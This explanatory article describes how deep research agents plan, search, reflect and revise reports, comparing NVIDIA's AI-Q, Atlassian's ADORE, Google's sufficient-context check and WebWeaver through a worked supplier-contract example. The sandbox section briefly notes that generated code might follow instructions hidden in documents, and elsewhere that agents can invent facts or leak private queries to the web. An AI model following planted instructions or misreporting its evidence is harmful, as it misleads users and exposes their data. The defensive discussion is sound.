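# AI agents that plan, write and revise reports from source documents, and how far they can be trusted

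## How an AI agent turns source material into a report

A report-writing agent is an AI system that takes a request and source material and returns a long report with citations. It plans, searches, reads and writes a draft, then criticises and revises the draft. The source material can be web pages, a company's databases or files that the user supplies. The industry usually calls such a system a "deep research agent". *Deep Research Agents*, a survey by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), defines it by reasoning and planning that change as the work goes on, and by repeated use of tools to gather and analyse outside information. The large AI companies sell these agents inside their chat assistants, and the chip maker NVIDIA publishes a blueprint for building one.

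Readers of the finished report see little of this work. They cannot tell which searches found nothing or which pages the agent never opened, yet how far they can trust the report depends a good deal on such steps.

For example, a purchasing manager might upload six supplier contracts (for freight, packaging, refrigeration, web hosting, payroll software and laboratory tests) and ask for a report on the risks of renewing them.

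### The parts of the system

The core of the agent is a large language model, a program that takes text and produces more text. The model can draw on what it learned in training and on its context, the text available to it at that moment. The context holds the instructions, the user's request, passages from documents and whatever the model has already written in the run. Its maximum length is measured in tokens, pieces of text of about three quarters of a word each. *Gemini Deep Research*, Google's page for its own agent, gives a limit of 1 million tokens.

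A model cannot open a file by itself. It writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives it an argument, such as a search tool and the words "freight notice period". An ordinary program reads the call, runs the search and adds the result to the model's context. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal agent with two tools and a command to stop. Its search tool returns the title, address and a snippet of each top result, and its fetch tool returns the whole page. Even with so few tools, an agent can miss evidence without any fault in its reasoning. The errors the paper lists include calls that the program cannot parse, calls to tools that do not exist, web addresses typed into a search box, and pages that block automated readers.

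Retrieval means finding passages in a document store or on the web and placing them in the model's context. *AI Insights*, guidance from the British government, describes the common method, in which software splits the documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers and stores the lists in a database built for fast similarity searches. The software then converts the question into numbers in the same way and retrieves the chunks whose numbers are closest. Text that resembles the question does not always answer it.

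The harness is the program around the model. It sets the steps, tools, memory and limits, and keeps calling the model until some condition ends the run. A harness can also let one model start others, called subagents, each with a narrower task and its own context. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the harness cuts off the context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent either orders more research or writes the report, and a separate agent then adds the citations.

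The subagents' work depends heavily on the instructions the lead agent writes. In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

### One answer, one retrieval, or a loop

There are three ways to use these parts to help the purchasing manager. The simplest is to have the model answer from its training alone. The six contracts weren't in its training data, so it can only write about supplier contracts in general, and any date it gives is a guess.

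In the second arrangement retrieval runs once. The harness searches the six files for passages that resemble "renewal risks", puts the best matches into the context, and the model writes its answer. This will usually turn up the clauses headed "Renewal". It may well miss a schedule at the back of the freight contract that changes the notice period without using the word. The model writes from whatever arrived, and no later step goes back to look. (Six contracts may fit whole into the context of a current model, in which case the harness need not search at all. Six hundred will not.)

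The third arrangement is a loop. The model writes a draft, reads it and describes what is missing. The harness uses that description to run a new search, and the model revises the draft. In an example from *AI Insights*, an agent finds that the government policy section of its renewable energy report is thin and possibly out of date, so it sends a second query for recent policy documents. A table in *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes standard retrieval systems, which follow a fixed workflow without reflection or managed memory of the task, from research agents, which have both and can change their workflow as they go.

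An early study by Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, measured the effect of extra searching. They had GPT-4 write articles on 100 recent Wikipedia topics using several methods, including their own system, STORM, which asks a series of questions and makes an outline before it writes. They measured how many of the people, places and other named things in the human-written article also appeared in the generated one, and had a second model grade the articles from 1 to 5.

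| Arrangement | Named things recovered | Organisation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5.1% | 4.60 | 4.16 |
| One retrieval | 7.6% | 4.22 | 4.08 |
| New retrieval for each section heading | 12.6% | 4.79 | 4.70 |
| STORM | 14.1% | 4.82 | 4.88 |

A single retrieval added facts but made the articles slightly worse organised. The large improvement came when the system searched again using its own section headings. When the experimenters kept STORM's research but removed the outline, recovery fell back to 7.4%, so the research alone was not enough. None of these systems searched again after reading a full draft, and the models are now old. The table therefore supports repeated, structured searching but does not show whether self-criticism helps.

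Loops cost more to run because they use more tokens. By Anthropic's count, agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems with several agents use about fifteen times as many. *AI Insights* says a loop can also reinforce its own errors or keep running without reaching a result, and recommends firm stopping rules. A single retrieval is faster and cheaper when a question has one answer in one place.

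### Reason, plan, reflect, refine

Product pages use these four verbs freely. Each refers to a call to the model, which takes in text and returns text.

The model reasons by writing working notes based on its whole current context, then writes a tool call or an answer. The notes are added to the context, where they influence the next step, but they are not part of the report. Anthropic's subagents write such notes after every search result to judge its quality and identify what is still missing.

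To plan, the model takes the request and whatever background it has, and writes a list. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, another survey, put this as *P* = [*s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₙ], where each *s* is a subgoal or a step. A second call turns each subgoal into search queries, and its input is the plan, the subgoal and the evidence so far. For the six contracts the plan might read:

1. List the renewal date, term and notice period in each contract.
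2. Check whether any schedule, side letter or amendment changes them.
3. Find what happens to the price on renewal.
4. Find what it costs to leave after renewal.
5. Rank the six contracts by risk, with clause numbers.

Shi and colleagues distinguish plans whose steps run in parallel, plans whose steps run in sequence, and plans that branch like a tree. Six subagents could do step 1 in parallel, one contract each, but step 5 has to wait for the other steps. In a tree-shaped plan, the agent drops unproductive branches. An invented or missing step affects everything after it. Without step 2, for example, the agent would have had no reason to look for amendments in later searches. Zhang and colleagues call current plans "often brittle", especially when the request is vague.

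The agent now searches, reads and drafts. One paragraph comes out like this:

> The freight contract renews for two years on 31 March 2027 unless the company gives 30 days' notice (freight, clause 14.2). The company must therefore write to the carrier by 1 March 2027. The packaging contract is riskier, because the supplier may set a new price on renewal (packaging, clause 9.1).

Reflection takes the draft, usually with the plan and the findings, and returns a criticism. The shortest form is in *General Agentic Memory Via Deep Research* (2025), where the model answers yes or no to the question whether it has all the information that the request needs, and after a "no" writes a new request for what is missing. Some checks need no model at all. *AI Insights* has simple code test first whether every mandatory field has an entry and whether dates are dates. For the freight paragraph the criticism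 might be:

> Clause 14.2 begins "subject to Schedule 4", but Schedule 4 has not been opened in any search. Step 2 of the plan is incomplete. The draft describes the packaging risk as greater but does not give the size of a possible price rise.

The harness runs two new searches. Schedule 4 turns out to replace 30 days with 90, and another clause of the packaging contract caps the price rise. Refinement then takes the request, the old draft, the criticism and the new findings, and returns a new draft:

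> The freight contract renews for two years on 31 March 2027. Clause 14.2 requires 30 days' notice, but Schedule 4 replaces this with 90 days, so the company must write to the carrier by 31 December 2026. This is the most urgent of the six renewals. The packaging supplier may raise its price by at most 5% (packaging, clause 9.3).

The deadline has moved forward by two months. The revision also adds a claim that the freight contract is the most urgent of the six. That claim depends on the dates the agent collected for the other five, so a rewrite can introduce errors as well as remove them.

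*Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, sets out the same cycle as an algorithm. It starts from a rough draft that the model writes mostly from its training. In each round, one call reads the request, the plan, the latest draft and all earlier questions and answers, and writes the next question. A second call searches on that question alone and returns a summarised answer. A third call reads the request, the draft and all the questions and answers, and rewrites the draft. The cycle ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the agent signals that it should stop. The search is inside the loop because earlier work had found that a model which revises its own output without outside information improves slowly and ends up with poor results. With the contracts, the model could not have found the number 90 by rereading its first paragraph,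 because the number wasn't there.

### A formal picture

Yu and colleagues describe the process formally. The user supplies a query *q*, the agent builds an evidence pool *D* = {*d*₁, … *d*ₙ} by repeated search and fetch, and the model writes a report *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*). They judge the report on three criteria, all of which a good report must meet. Grounding, *G*(*r*, *D*), is whether the evidence supports the claims. Consistency, *C*(*r*, *D*), is whether the report deals properly with sources that disagree. Completeness, *U*(*r*, *q*), is whether the report does what the user asked.

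Grounding and consistency both depend on *D*, which contains only what the agent happened to collect. The first freight paragraph was wrong about the deadline by two months, even though it was well grounded and consistent. Clause 14.2 does give 30 days, and the schedule that contradicted it was not in *D*.

The formula also leaves out the order of events. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a run as a state that changes step by step. The state holds the plan, the evidence and the intermediate texts. At each step the agent picks one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), and the output becomes part of the next state. The report comes from the last state. In this description, a mistaken note from step 3 becomes an input to step 4 and is treated the same as a web page.

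To score many reports, evaluators write a rubric, which lists the points a good report on the question should contain. A language model, called an LLM judge, then marks each report against the rubric. Anthropic's judge used broader criteria, including factual accuracy, citation accuracy and completeness. Human testers still caught problems it missed, such as early versions of the agent choosing content farms over academic papers.

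### Where the loop came from

The draft-and-criticise cycle took its present form in 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model with three prompts. The first produced an output, the second asked for specific feedback on it, and the third asked for a rewrite using all earlier outputs and feedback, for up to four rounds. The average gain was about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, including dialogue, code and acronyms. There was almost no gain in mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, so the model could correct errors it had failed to find itself.

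In the same year, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among an actor that attempts a task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a model that turns the score into a written lesson. The lesson stays in memory for the next attempt. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. But the method needs some signal of success or failure. In the question-answering tests, that signal came from comparing the agent's answer with the known correct answer, which the purchasing manager doesn't have.

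STORM bases its articles on source documents. For each topic, it reads the tables of contents of related Wikipedia articles and derives several points of view from them. It then simulates conversations in which a "writer" with one of these points of view questions an "expert" who answers from web searches. STORM uses the conversations to shape an outline, then writes the article section by section. Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared 20 of its articles with those of the best simpler system, and Shao and colleagues report 26 preferences for STORM and 14 for the other system. But seven of the ten editors found STORM's articles emotional or not neutral, a tone that came from the web sources, and some articles connected facts that no source had connected.

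Commercial products followed within the year. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) announced Google's agent in December 2024. The agent proposed a plan for the user to "revise or approve", then searched, read, and searched again based on what it had found. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) announced OpenAI's agent in February 2025. OpenAI had trained the model on hard browsing and reasoning tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs, and the model learned to plan and backtrack through this training. Huang and colleagues date Perplexity's and xAI's agents to the same month and Microsoft's to March.

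### What "teammate" claims beyond "tool"

With a search engine, the user looks at the results and decides what to do next. Software makers now describe report-writing agents as teammates, or in Google's phrase as a step towards "a true collaborative partner", to which the user can delegate more of the work. OpenAI promised an agent that does work "independently" for 5 to 30 minutes, with the user handing over the choice of what to search for and when to stop. Google's agent can read a user's Gmail, Drive and Chat as well as the web, if the user allows it. Nobody has to watch it work, and users can switch off the computer and wait for a notification.

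The same companies also advertise that users can supervise their agents. Citron's announcement describes the agent as working "under your supervision", and in February 2026 OpenAI added a way to follow a run in real time and interrupt it with corrections or new sources. At launch OpenAI had warned that its agent could invent facts, fail to distinguish rumours from authoritative information and fail to convey its uncertainty, all of which are reasons to supervise it.

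*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in academic research up to June 2026, finds that AI systems often produce plausible work faster than they can show it to be correct, and that the most reliable arrangement keeps judgement and responsibility with people. Supervision is easy with six contracts, because the purchasing manager can open the freight contract and turn to Schedule 4. It is harder when an agent uses many more sources, and Google's agent can browse hundreds of websites for a single report.

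## Two research agents for an organisation's own documents

The purchasing manager's six contracts are not on the web. A company that wants reports from its contracts, minutes and manuals needs an agent that can search them, and many companies want to run that agent on computers they control. NVIDIA's blueprint, AI-Q, is one such agent. Engineers at Atlassian, which makes the workplace software Jira and Confluence, have described another, called ADORE. The two differ most in their rules for when to stop searching. An agent has to stop at some point to produce a report, but if it stops before opening Schedule 4 of the freight contract, it gives the manager the wrong deadline.

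### AI-Q in 2025

Before anyone can request a report, NVIDIA's software extracts text, tables and charts from the company's files and loads them into a searchable store. The README for the 2025 version, the introductory page that accompanies the code, lists five steps for producing a report. Given a topic and a preferred structure, the agent plans the report, searches the data sources, writes the report, "reflects on gaps in the report for further queries" and finishes the report with a list of sources.

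The harness sends the plan's research questions to the document store in parallel, and a model checks whether the results for each one are relevant. If they fall short, the harness sends that question to Tavily, a commercial web search service. IBM's guide to running AI-Q on its own hardware presents searching internal documents first as a way to improve accuracy while "maintaining data sovereignty". The claim about data sovereignty holds only while no question goes to Tavily, because a web query can carry private details out of the company.

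Relevance is also a weak test for a contract. Clause 14.2 is relevant to a question about freight notice, so the judge passes it even though Schedule 4 overrides it. When the store returns nothing useful, the fallback can return a web page on standard freight terms that looks like an answer to a question only this contract can settle.

In its sizing guide for version 1.2.0, NVIDIA divides the work between two models. Its own Nemotron Super 49B reasons over the organisation's documents. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B makes the plan, judges the search results and decides whether to search the web. It also writes the report, so the same model judges whether the evidence is good enough and writes from it.

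NVIDIA's pages use "reflect" in different senses. In *Build and Run Secure, Data-Driven AI Agents*, NVIDIA's guide to running AI-Q on Amazon's cloud, "Reflect" is the step that passes the gathered material to the report-writing model, before there is a draft to criticise. In NVIDIA's launch post, "continuous reflection process" means breaking a problem into parts and refining the retrieval. The document-search software underneath AI-Q also has an optional reflection feature. As IBM describes it, this feature rewords the query before retrieval and afterwards checks the answer against the retrieved text.

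According to the README, the 2025 version of the agent writes a report, looks for gaps in it and searches again. NVIDIA's *biomedical aiq research agent*, a variant for drug research, has the same five steps. NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, the code documentation for version 2.1, describes how the later version works. A coordinating model, the orchestrator, sends out a researcher and writes or updates draft sections from the findings. It then checks the draft for gaps and turns them into follow-up queries. By default it runs this loop twice. The "Reflect" step in the Amazon guide is ordinary final writing.

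In the sizing guide's tests of the 2025 version, an average session turned a request of about 20 tokens into roughly 20,000 tokens of output, and NVIDIA's engineers saw at least two rounds of checking for relevance in each run. The first few users in a queue got their reports in about 6 minutes, while later users waited 17 to 20. The tests measured only speed. NVIDIA's launch post says that reflection "improves the quality and reliability" of the output but reports no experiment to support this.

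### The redesign of 2026

By February 2026, NVIDIA's product page described a larger system, which the company now calls the NVIDIA Deep Researcher Agent. An intent classifier first sorts each request, in a single model call, into conversation, a quick lookup or deep research. A sample configuration from NVIDIA limits the quick path to ten model turns and five tool calls. According to NVIDIA's overview page, *Agents*, the quick path takes 30 to 60 seconds and the deep path takes 2 to 10 minutes.

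According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, ordinary code in the harness switches a quick lookup to deep research if the answer is empty or its last 800 characters contain "unable to find", "need more research" or "i don't have enough information". This check is predictable and takes little compute, but it catches only failures acknowledged in the answer. Suppose the purchasing manager asks how much notice the carrier needs. The classifier may well choose the quick path, and the agent then finds clause 14.2 and answers "30 days" without qualification. The answer contains none of the phrases, so deep research does not start.

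On the deep path, a clarifier may first ask the user a question. A model decides whether the request is ambiguous, and the harness allows three exchanges by default. In the sample dialogue in NVIDIA's *Clarifier Agent*, the agent asks whether to cover renewable energy adoption in all G7 countries or only some, and the user chooses Germany and Japan. With the contracts, it could usefully ask whether "risk" means price, dates or liability.

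In version 2.1, the clarifier also let a user review and approve the plan before deep research began, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* for that release. Plan approval was off by default, as the 2.1 edition of NVIDIA's *Clarifier Agent* shows, and the harness approved the plan automatically after ten rounds of comments. In version 2.2 the clarifier only collects missing context, and the planner makes the plan later, inside the deep-research workflow.

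The 2.2 edition of NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent* sets out that workflow:

1. An optional source router recommends which data sources to try and in what order.
2. A planner runs some searches of its own, then writes a plan with self-contained research questions and a list of what the answer must include.
3. Up to six researchers work at once, one question each. Each returns notes with findings, sources, gaps and a judgement of the evidence.
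4. A writer reads the plan, the notes and the captured sources, and writes the whole report. It has no search tools.
5. A program checks the citations.

Code enforces some limits in this design, but others are only instructions to a model. If the purchasing manager deselects web search, the harness removes the tool before the run starts, and no model can restore it. If the plan lists the contract store as the preferred source, the researcher still has every permitted tool and could search the web first. Operators may overlook that the user's selection affects only tools they have registered as data sources. Any other configured tool stays active even when the user selects nothing.

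The biggest change is that the normal flow no longer includes the draft-and-reflect loop. A researcher can still try several tools on its own question, but once the notes reach the writer, no step sends gaps back to be searched. If some researchers fail, the orchestrator may repeat only the failed or missing questions. If a researcher notes "Schedule 4 not opened", the writer cannot open it, so the report can at best disclose the gap. The report is easier to check, though, because the writer's evidence is fixed and a reader can compare the report with the notes. NVIDIA's documentation does not compare the quality of reports from the two designs.

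The citation check compares every address in the report with a list of the sources that the tools actually returned. It deletes citations that match nothing and logs the reason. This catches invented references but doesn't test whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. If the agent retrieved the freight contract, a citation to page 15 passes whether that page gives 30 days or 90. The check is also somewhat lenient about page numbers. When it deletes a citation, NVIDIA describes no step that also removes the unsupported sentence. The check always ran in version 2.1. In 2.2 it runs by default, but an operator can switch it off.

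### Where the generated code runs

A report on six contracts may need a chart or a calculation, which the agent can produce by writing and running a program. Running this code on a machine that also holds passwords and contracts is dangerous, because the code may be faulty or may follow an instruction hidden in a document. The 2026 version can run it in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the rest of the system. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Deployment*, the guide to one of the two available sandboxes, describes a setup in which only the generated code goes inside the sandbox. The model calls, retrieval tools, credentials and report state stay on the host machine. Before any code runs, the harness checks that the security policy in force is exactly the one it submitted, and stops if it is not. NVIDIA's *Deep Research Sandbox Notes* adds that each job gets a fresh sandbox, which the harness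 deletes when the job ends.

NVIDIA makes a broader promise on its product page, where it describes the code as running "without moving inference, source credentials, or enterprise data out" of the main process. The deployment guide supports this for the credentials. For company data, it can be true only of the document store as a whole, because a program that charts five years of freight prices needs the prices. The model must either write them into the program or put them in a file the program can read. NVIDIA also provides a policy that blocks network access from the sandbox, which limits where the prices can go.

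NVIDIA calls the OpenShell integration experimental until a set of tests passes on Linux. On a Mac, the demonstration mode may run without full file protection, and OpenShell cannot yet cap a job's memory or processor use as AI-Q allows. The documentation is also inconsistent about when jobs may share a sandbox. NVIDIA's *Example*, a tutorial on the sandbox, has OpenShell jobs share one sandbox prepared in advance, for use by a single trusted operator, but the sandbox notes allow sharing only for debugging. Anyone relying on the separation between jobs would have to test the installed version.

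### ADORE and its memory bank

*Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ADORE, short for Adaptive Deep Orchestration for Research in Enterprise. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for writing from retrieved passages. All seven authors work at Atlassian, which sells a report-writing agent called Rovo Deep Research. Atlassian's post on the second version of that product describes the same grounding, planning and execution agents, "Self-Evolution Engine" for rewriting queries, memory bank and 77% win rate over ChatGPT. ADORE is almost certainly the research name for the engine of Rovo Deep Research v2, though it may be a slightly later build, since its benchmark scores are a little higher.

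The first version of Rovo Deep Research made a plan, carried it out and showed the user only the result. Atlassian found that many of the reports were accurate but shallow, and that people typed requests as vague as "Help me understand our AI strategy risks". The second version first asks about scope, then shows a plan that the user can accept or edit before the main search begins.

The memory bank is a store of evidence divided by report section. For each section it holds the sources and excerpts that the writer may use, the links between claims and evidence, and a list of what the section has to support. After one search, the part for the freight contract might look like this:

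| Section | What it must support | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Notice periods | Notice needed to stop the freight renewal | Clause 14.2: 30 days |
| Changes to the terms | Any schedule or side letter that alters the notice | None |
| Price on renewal | How the new freight price is set | Clause 11: last year's price plus inflation |

The procedure runs as follows:

1. A grounding agent asks clarifying questions, and a planning agent writes a plan with sections, priorities and criteria for success. The user accepts or edits it.
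2. A report agent drafts an outline from the plan.
3. The execution agent searches the company's sources and, where needed, the web.
4. A reflection step compares the evidence with the outline and identifies missing sections and weak support. The agent rewrites its queries and searches again.
5. The report agent revises the outline to fit the new evidence.
6. The execution agent checks whether the evidence and citations satisfy the plan. If they don't, it returns to step 3 for the weak sections.
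7. The report agent writes each section from that section's evidence alone.

The loop ends when, for every section *i*, the stored evidence *M*ᵢ covers *R*ᵢ, the list of things that section must support. You et al. also require "citation stability", but they do not define it. They give no formula for "covers", no threshold and no maximum number of rounds. Another team could build something similar from this description but could not reproduce the rule.

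ADORE's reflection step mostly checks evidence against an outline, whereas the AI-Q 2.1 orchestrator reads a draft and looks for gaps. Gaps can be hard to notice in a fluent draft, and are easier to spot in ADORE's memory bank, where they appear as empty rows.

The last step, which You and colleagues call "memory-locked synthesis", is meant to make every claim traceable. It also keeps the context short, which helps because models often overlook material in a long context. But a link from a claim to an excerpt shows only where the claim came from, and the model can still misread the excerpt. Dividing the evidence by section can also lead to contradictions. If clause 14.2 is in one section's store and Schedule 4 is in another's, each section can match its own evidence and the report can still give two different notice periods. Long sources are stored as summaries with their citations attached.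 If a summary of clause 14.2 leaves out "subject to Schedule 4", the citation is still correct, but nothing in the summary shows that Schedule 4 needs to be checked too.

Citation accuracy is the obvious thing to measure in such a system, but You and colleagues leave it to future work. Atlassian's plans for the product also include a factual-accuracy metric and better citation metrics. For now, the claim that ADORE's reports are traceable and grounded rests on a description of how the system works.

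### What ADORE's scores measure

The published tests concern the general quality of the reports. DeepResearch Bench is a public set of 100 research tasks written by experts in their fields. Its scoring method, RACE, has an LLM judge compare a report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. The weights change with the task. For a market analysis of portfolio-management software they were 0.35 for comprehensiveness, 0.30 for insight, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.15 for readability. ADORE came first overall:

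| System | Overall | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instructions | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADORE | 52.65 | 52.22 | 54.37 | 51.11 | 52.18 |
| Tavily Research | 52.44 | 52.84 | 53.59 | 51.92 | 49.21 |
| ThinkDepthAI | 52.43 | 52.02 | 53.88 | 52.04 | 50.12 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.45 | 46.46 | 43.73 | 49.39 | 47.22 |
| Claude Research | 45.00 | 45.34 | 42.79 | 47.58 | 44.66 |

ADORE's overall lead over Tavily is 0.21 points, with no estimate of how much the scores vary between runs. Searching until every section has its evidence should help most with comprehensiveness, but ADORE comes second to Tavily on that measure. It beats Tavily on insight and especially readability, so these figures give little support to the stopping rule.

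NVIDIA has also announced that AI-Q ranked first on DeepResearch Bench. The version it describes there repeatedly cycled through planning, gathering and writing, so the ranking applies to that looped design and not to version 2.2.

Atlassian's internal benchmark comes closer to the purchasing manager's situation. The company took good reports from its own Confluence pages, derived the questions they answered, and had the agent write new reports on those questions. A score of 50 means the agent's report was rated equal to the human-written original. ADORE scored 64.11, up from 62.72 in the earlier Rovo post. You et al. call this a 14.11% improvement over people, but it is 14.11 points above parity. Atlassian does not state whether the agent could search the original reports during the test. If it could, the task was partly to find the answer and rewrite it.

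The 77% figure comes from DeepConsult, a public set of consulting questions. In a blind comparison, an LLM judge rated ADORE's reports better than those of ChatGPT Deep Research in 77.21% of cases, tied in 18.38% and worse in 4.41%. No human readers took part, and the report judged better was not necessarily the more accurate one.

You et al. did not test ADORE with its coverage rule switched off or replaced with a fixed two rounds. Its rankings therefore do not show how much the memory bank contributes compared with the underlying model, the web search or the writing prompts. Atlassian claims that the coverage rule improves reports, but these results do not establish that.

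### Google's check for sufficient context

Google's system uses the user's question to decide when to stop searching, and does not need a plan divided into sections. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a "sufficient context agent" that runs after each search. It receives the question, the retrieved passages and a rough draft of the answer, and judges whether the context is sufficient. If not, it writes down what is missing and what to search for next.

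Their example is a doctor who asks about the medications, diet and allergic reactions of a patient named John Doe after knee surgery. The first search finds the medications and the diet. The check compares these with the question, reports that allergies are missing and suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events". A second search finds the entry in files the first missed, the check passes, and another model writes the answer. Because the doctor's question names the information needed, the check has much more to work with than it would for a request such as "Report on the risks of renewing these contracts".

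Google tested the whole system on FramesQA, which has 824 questions and 2,676 PDF documents. Many questions need several lookups, such as which of the two most-watched television finales ran longer and by how much. With three unrelated document collections added as a distraction, the system answered 90.1% of the questions correctly, according to an LLM judge that had the right answers. Rashtchian and Juan also report accuracy gains of "up to 34%" over standard retrieval. The gain can't be credited to the sufficiency check alone, because their system also plans, rewrites queries and repeats searches, while the standard one retrieves only once.

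The check draws on *Sufficient Context* (2024), which introduced a model that labels retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient for answering a question. The paper found that language models frequently give false answers even when the text is sufficient, so an agent can stop searching at the right moment and still get the answer wrong. A method that let models decline some questions cut false answers by 2 to 10% among the questions they answered. The experiments covered short questions, not reports, and the paper mentioned repeated searching only as a possible use for the label.

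### The six contracts under each rule

Adding one more condition to the freight contract shows how the rules differ. Suppose the 90 days in Schedule 4 apply unless a side letter provides otherwise, and a side letter gives 120 days. The company must then write to the carrier by 1 December 2026. The payroll contract has all its terms in the main text, with no schedule or side letter.

The outcomes below are worked out from the published rules, assuming that each search opens one more document in the chain and that the models correctly read what they find.

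| Rule | Freight deadline in the report | Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds (AI-Q 2.1) | 31 December 2026, 30 days too late | Second round finds nothing new |
| Evidence coverage (ADORE), plan asks about amendments | 1 December 2026, correct | May keep looking for amendments that do not exist |
| Evidence coverage (ADORE), plan does not ask | 1 March 2027, 90 days too late | Stops after one round |
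| Sufficient context (Google) | Depends on whether the judge sees "subject to Schedule 4" | May keep looking if the manager asked about amendments |

The two-round rule guarantees that the run ends, but it fails here because the chain has three links. The first round finds the clause and the second finds the schedule, which leaves no round for the third link. On payroll the same rule stops too late, though this wastes only a few minutes and some tokens. An operator could raise the limit to three, but the next contract might have four links.

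Under its rule, ADORE follows the chain only if the plan requires evidence about amendments. Without that requirement, clause 14.2 satisfies the notice section at once, and ADORE stops one document earlier than AI-Q. With it, the payroll contract is a problem, because the contract has no amendments and no passage saying so. The audit can keep finding the section unsupported however many times the agent searches. A workable version needs a firm limit on rounds and a way to store "searched all payroll files, found no amendment" as evidence.

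Google's check has the same problem confirming that something is absent. If John Doe had not had an allergic reaction, his notes might not mention one, and the check would have no passage to approve. With the freight contract, the result depends on how the software split the document. If the retrieved chunk begins after the words "subject to Schedule 4", the judge gets a plain statement of 30 days, which looks like a full answer to a question about notice. If the chunk includes those words, a careful judge sends the agent back for the schedule.

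ADORE revises its outline after each search, so if it finds a passage that mentions Schedule 4, it can add the requirement that the original plan left out.

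## Three ways to plan and revise a long report

ADORE can change its outline after every search, while AI-Q 2.2 fixes its plan before the researchers start. Other developers also disagree about when to fix the plan, and about how much of a draft an agent should rewrite. In *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025), an agent from the Chinese technology company Alibaba keeps changing its outline while it searches, then writes each section once. The agent in *AgentCPM-Report* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts writing from a bare list of headings and extends the list after reading its own draft. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the Chinese delivery company Meituan that settles a detailed specification first, drafts the sections in parallel and then edits them one at a time. All three teams ran ablations, experiments that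 remove or change one part of a system to measure how much its score changes.

### What the benchmarks measure

DeepResearch Bench, which Atlassian also used for ADORE, spreads its 100 tasks over 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. It combines the judge's scores for the agent's report and the reference report in this way:

score = 100 × *S*(agent) / (*S*(agent) + *S*(reference))

A report as good as the reference scores 50. Near that point, a one-point lead means the judge's raw score was about 4% higher. The reference reports come from the April 2025 version of Google's agent. Citation accuracy, a separate measure, is the share of cited statements that the cited page supports.

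The judge has also changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the WebWeaver and AgentCPM teams used, to GPT-5.5, which Meituan used for LongCat. OpenAI's 2025 agent scores 46.45 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47.84 with GPT-5.5, so a one-point difference between LongCat and the other two systems means little.

DeepResearch Bench II tests whether a report contains particular facts and inferences. Its 132 tasks come from investigative articles by experts, which it breaks down into 9,430 rubric points, about 70 per task. The points cover recall of information, analysis and presentation. A report passes a point only if it contains the required fact or inference, and any required figure has to match. To discourage copying, the benchmark gives −1 for a point if the supporting sentence cites the original article. A score of 51 therefore means that a report met about half of the points, and false sentences about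 subjects the points don't cover do not lower it.

ResearchRubrics has 101 realistic requests and 2,593 criteria written by experts. Some criteria are explicit in the request, while others are implicit, meaning that a competent reader would expect them without asking. Each criterion has a weight, and a report loses marks for faults listed as negative criteria.

### WebWeaver changes the outline as evidence arrives

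Li and colleagues object to two common ways of ordering the work. An agent that writes its outline before searching has to rely on what the model remembers, which may be out of date. An agent that searches first and then fixes the outline can plan only around what its early, undirected searches found. An average WebWeaver run on DeepResearch Bench saves 112 pages and about 67,000 tokens of evidence. A model with all of that in its context when writing may overlook details or let material for one section influence another.

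WebWeaver splits the work between a planner and a writer:

1. The planner searches the web. A helper model chooses the promising results, writes a short summary of each page for the planner, and saves quotations and data in a memory bank.
2. The planner writes or revises the outline and lists under each section the evidence that belongs to it.
3. The planner returns to step 1 until it judges the outline complete and well supported.
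4. The writer takes one section, retrieves only the evidence listed under it, makes notes and writes the section.
5. The harness removes that evidence from the context, and the writer moves to the next section.

The memory bank resembles ADORE's. The writer can read the sections it has already written, but the loop has no step for revising them. Section 2 would stay unchanged even if the evidence for section 7 contradicted it.

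WebWeaver, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as its model, scored 50.58 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 49.71 for Google's agent. Its citation accuracy was 93.37%, and Google's was 78.30%. On DeepConsult's consulting questions, the judge preferred WebWeaver's reports in 66.86% of comparisons and OpenAI's in 22.67%.

To test whether revising the outline improves the report, Li and colleagues took tasks on which the planner had produced three versions of the outline and had the writer produce a report from each. Comprehensiveness rose from 48.85 with the first outline to 50.82 with the third, and insight rose from 46.33 to 48.35. Ratings from a judge that read only the outlines rose from 81.9 to 92.3. But the planner had also searched more by the time it wrote the third version, so some of the gain may come from the additional evidence. To separate the two effects, the experiment would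 have to pair the first outline with all the evidence. It also covers only tasks on which the planner chose to revise the outline that often, and the average run had about two rounds.

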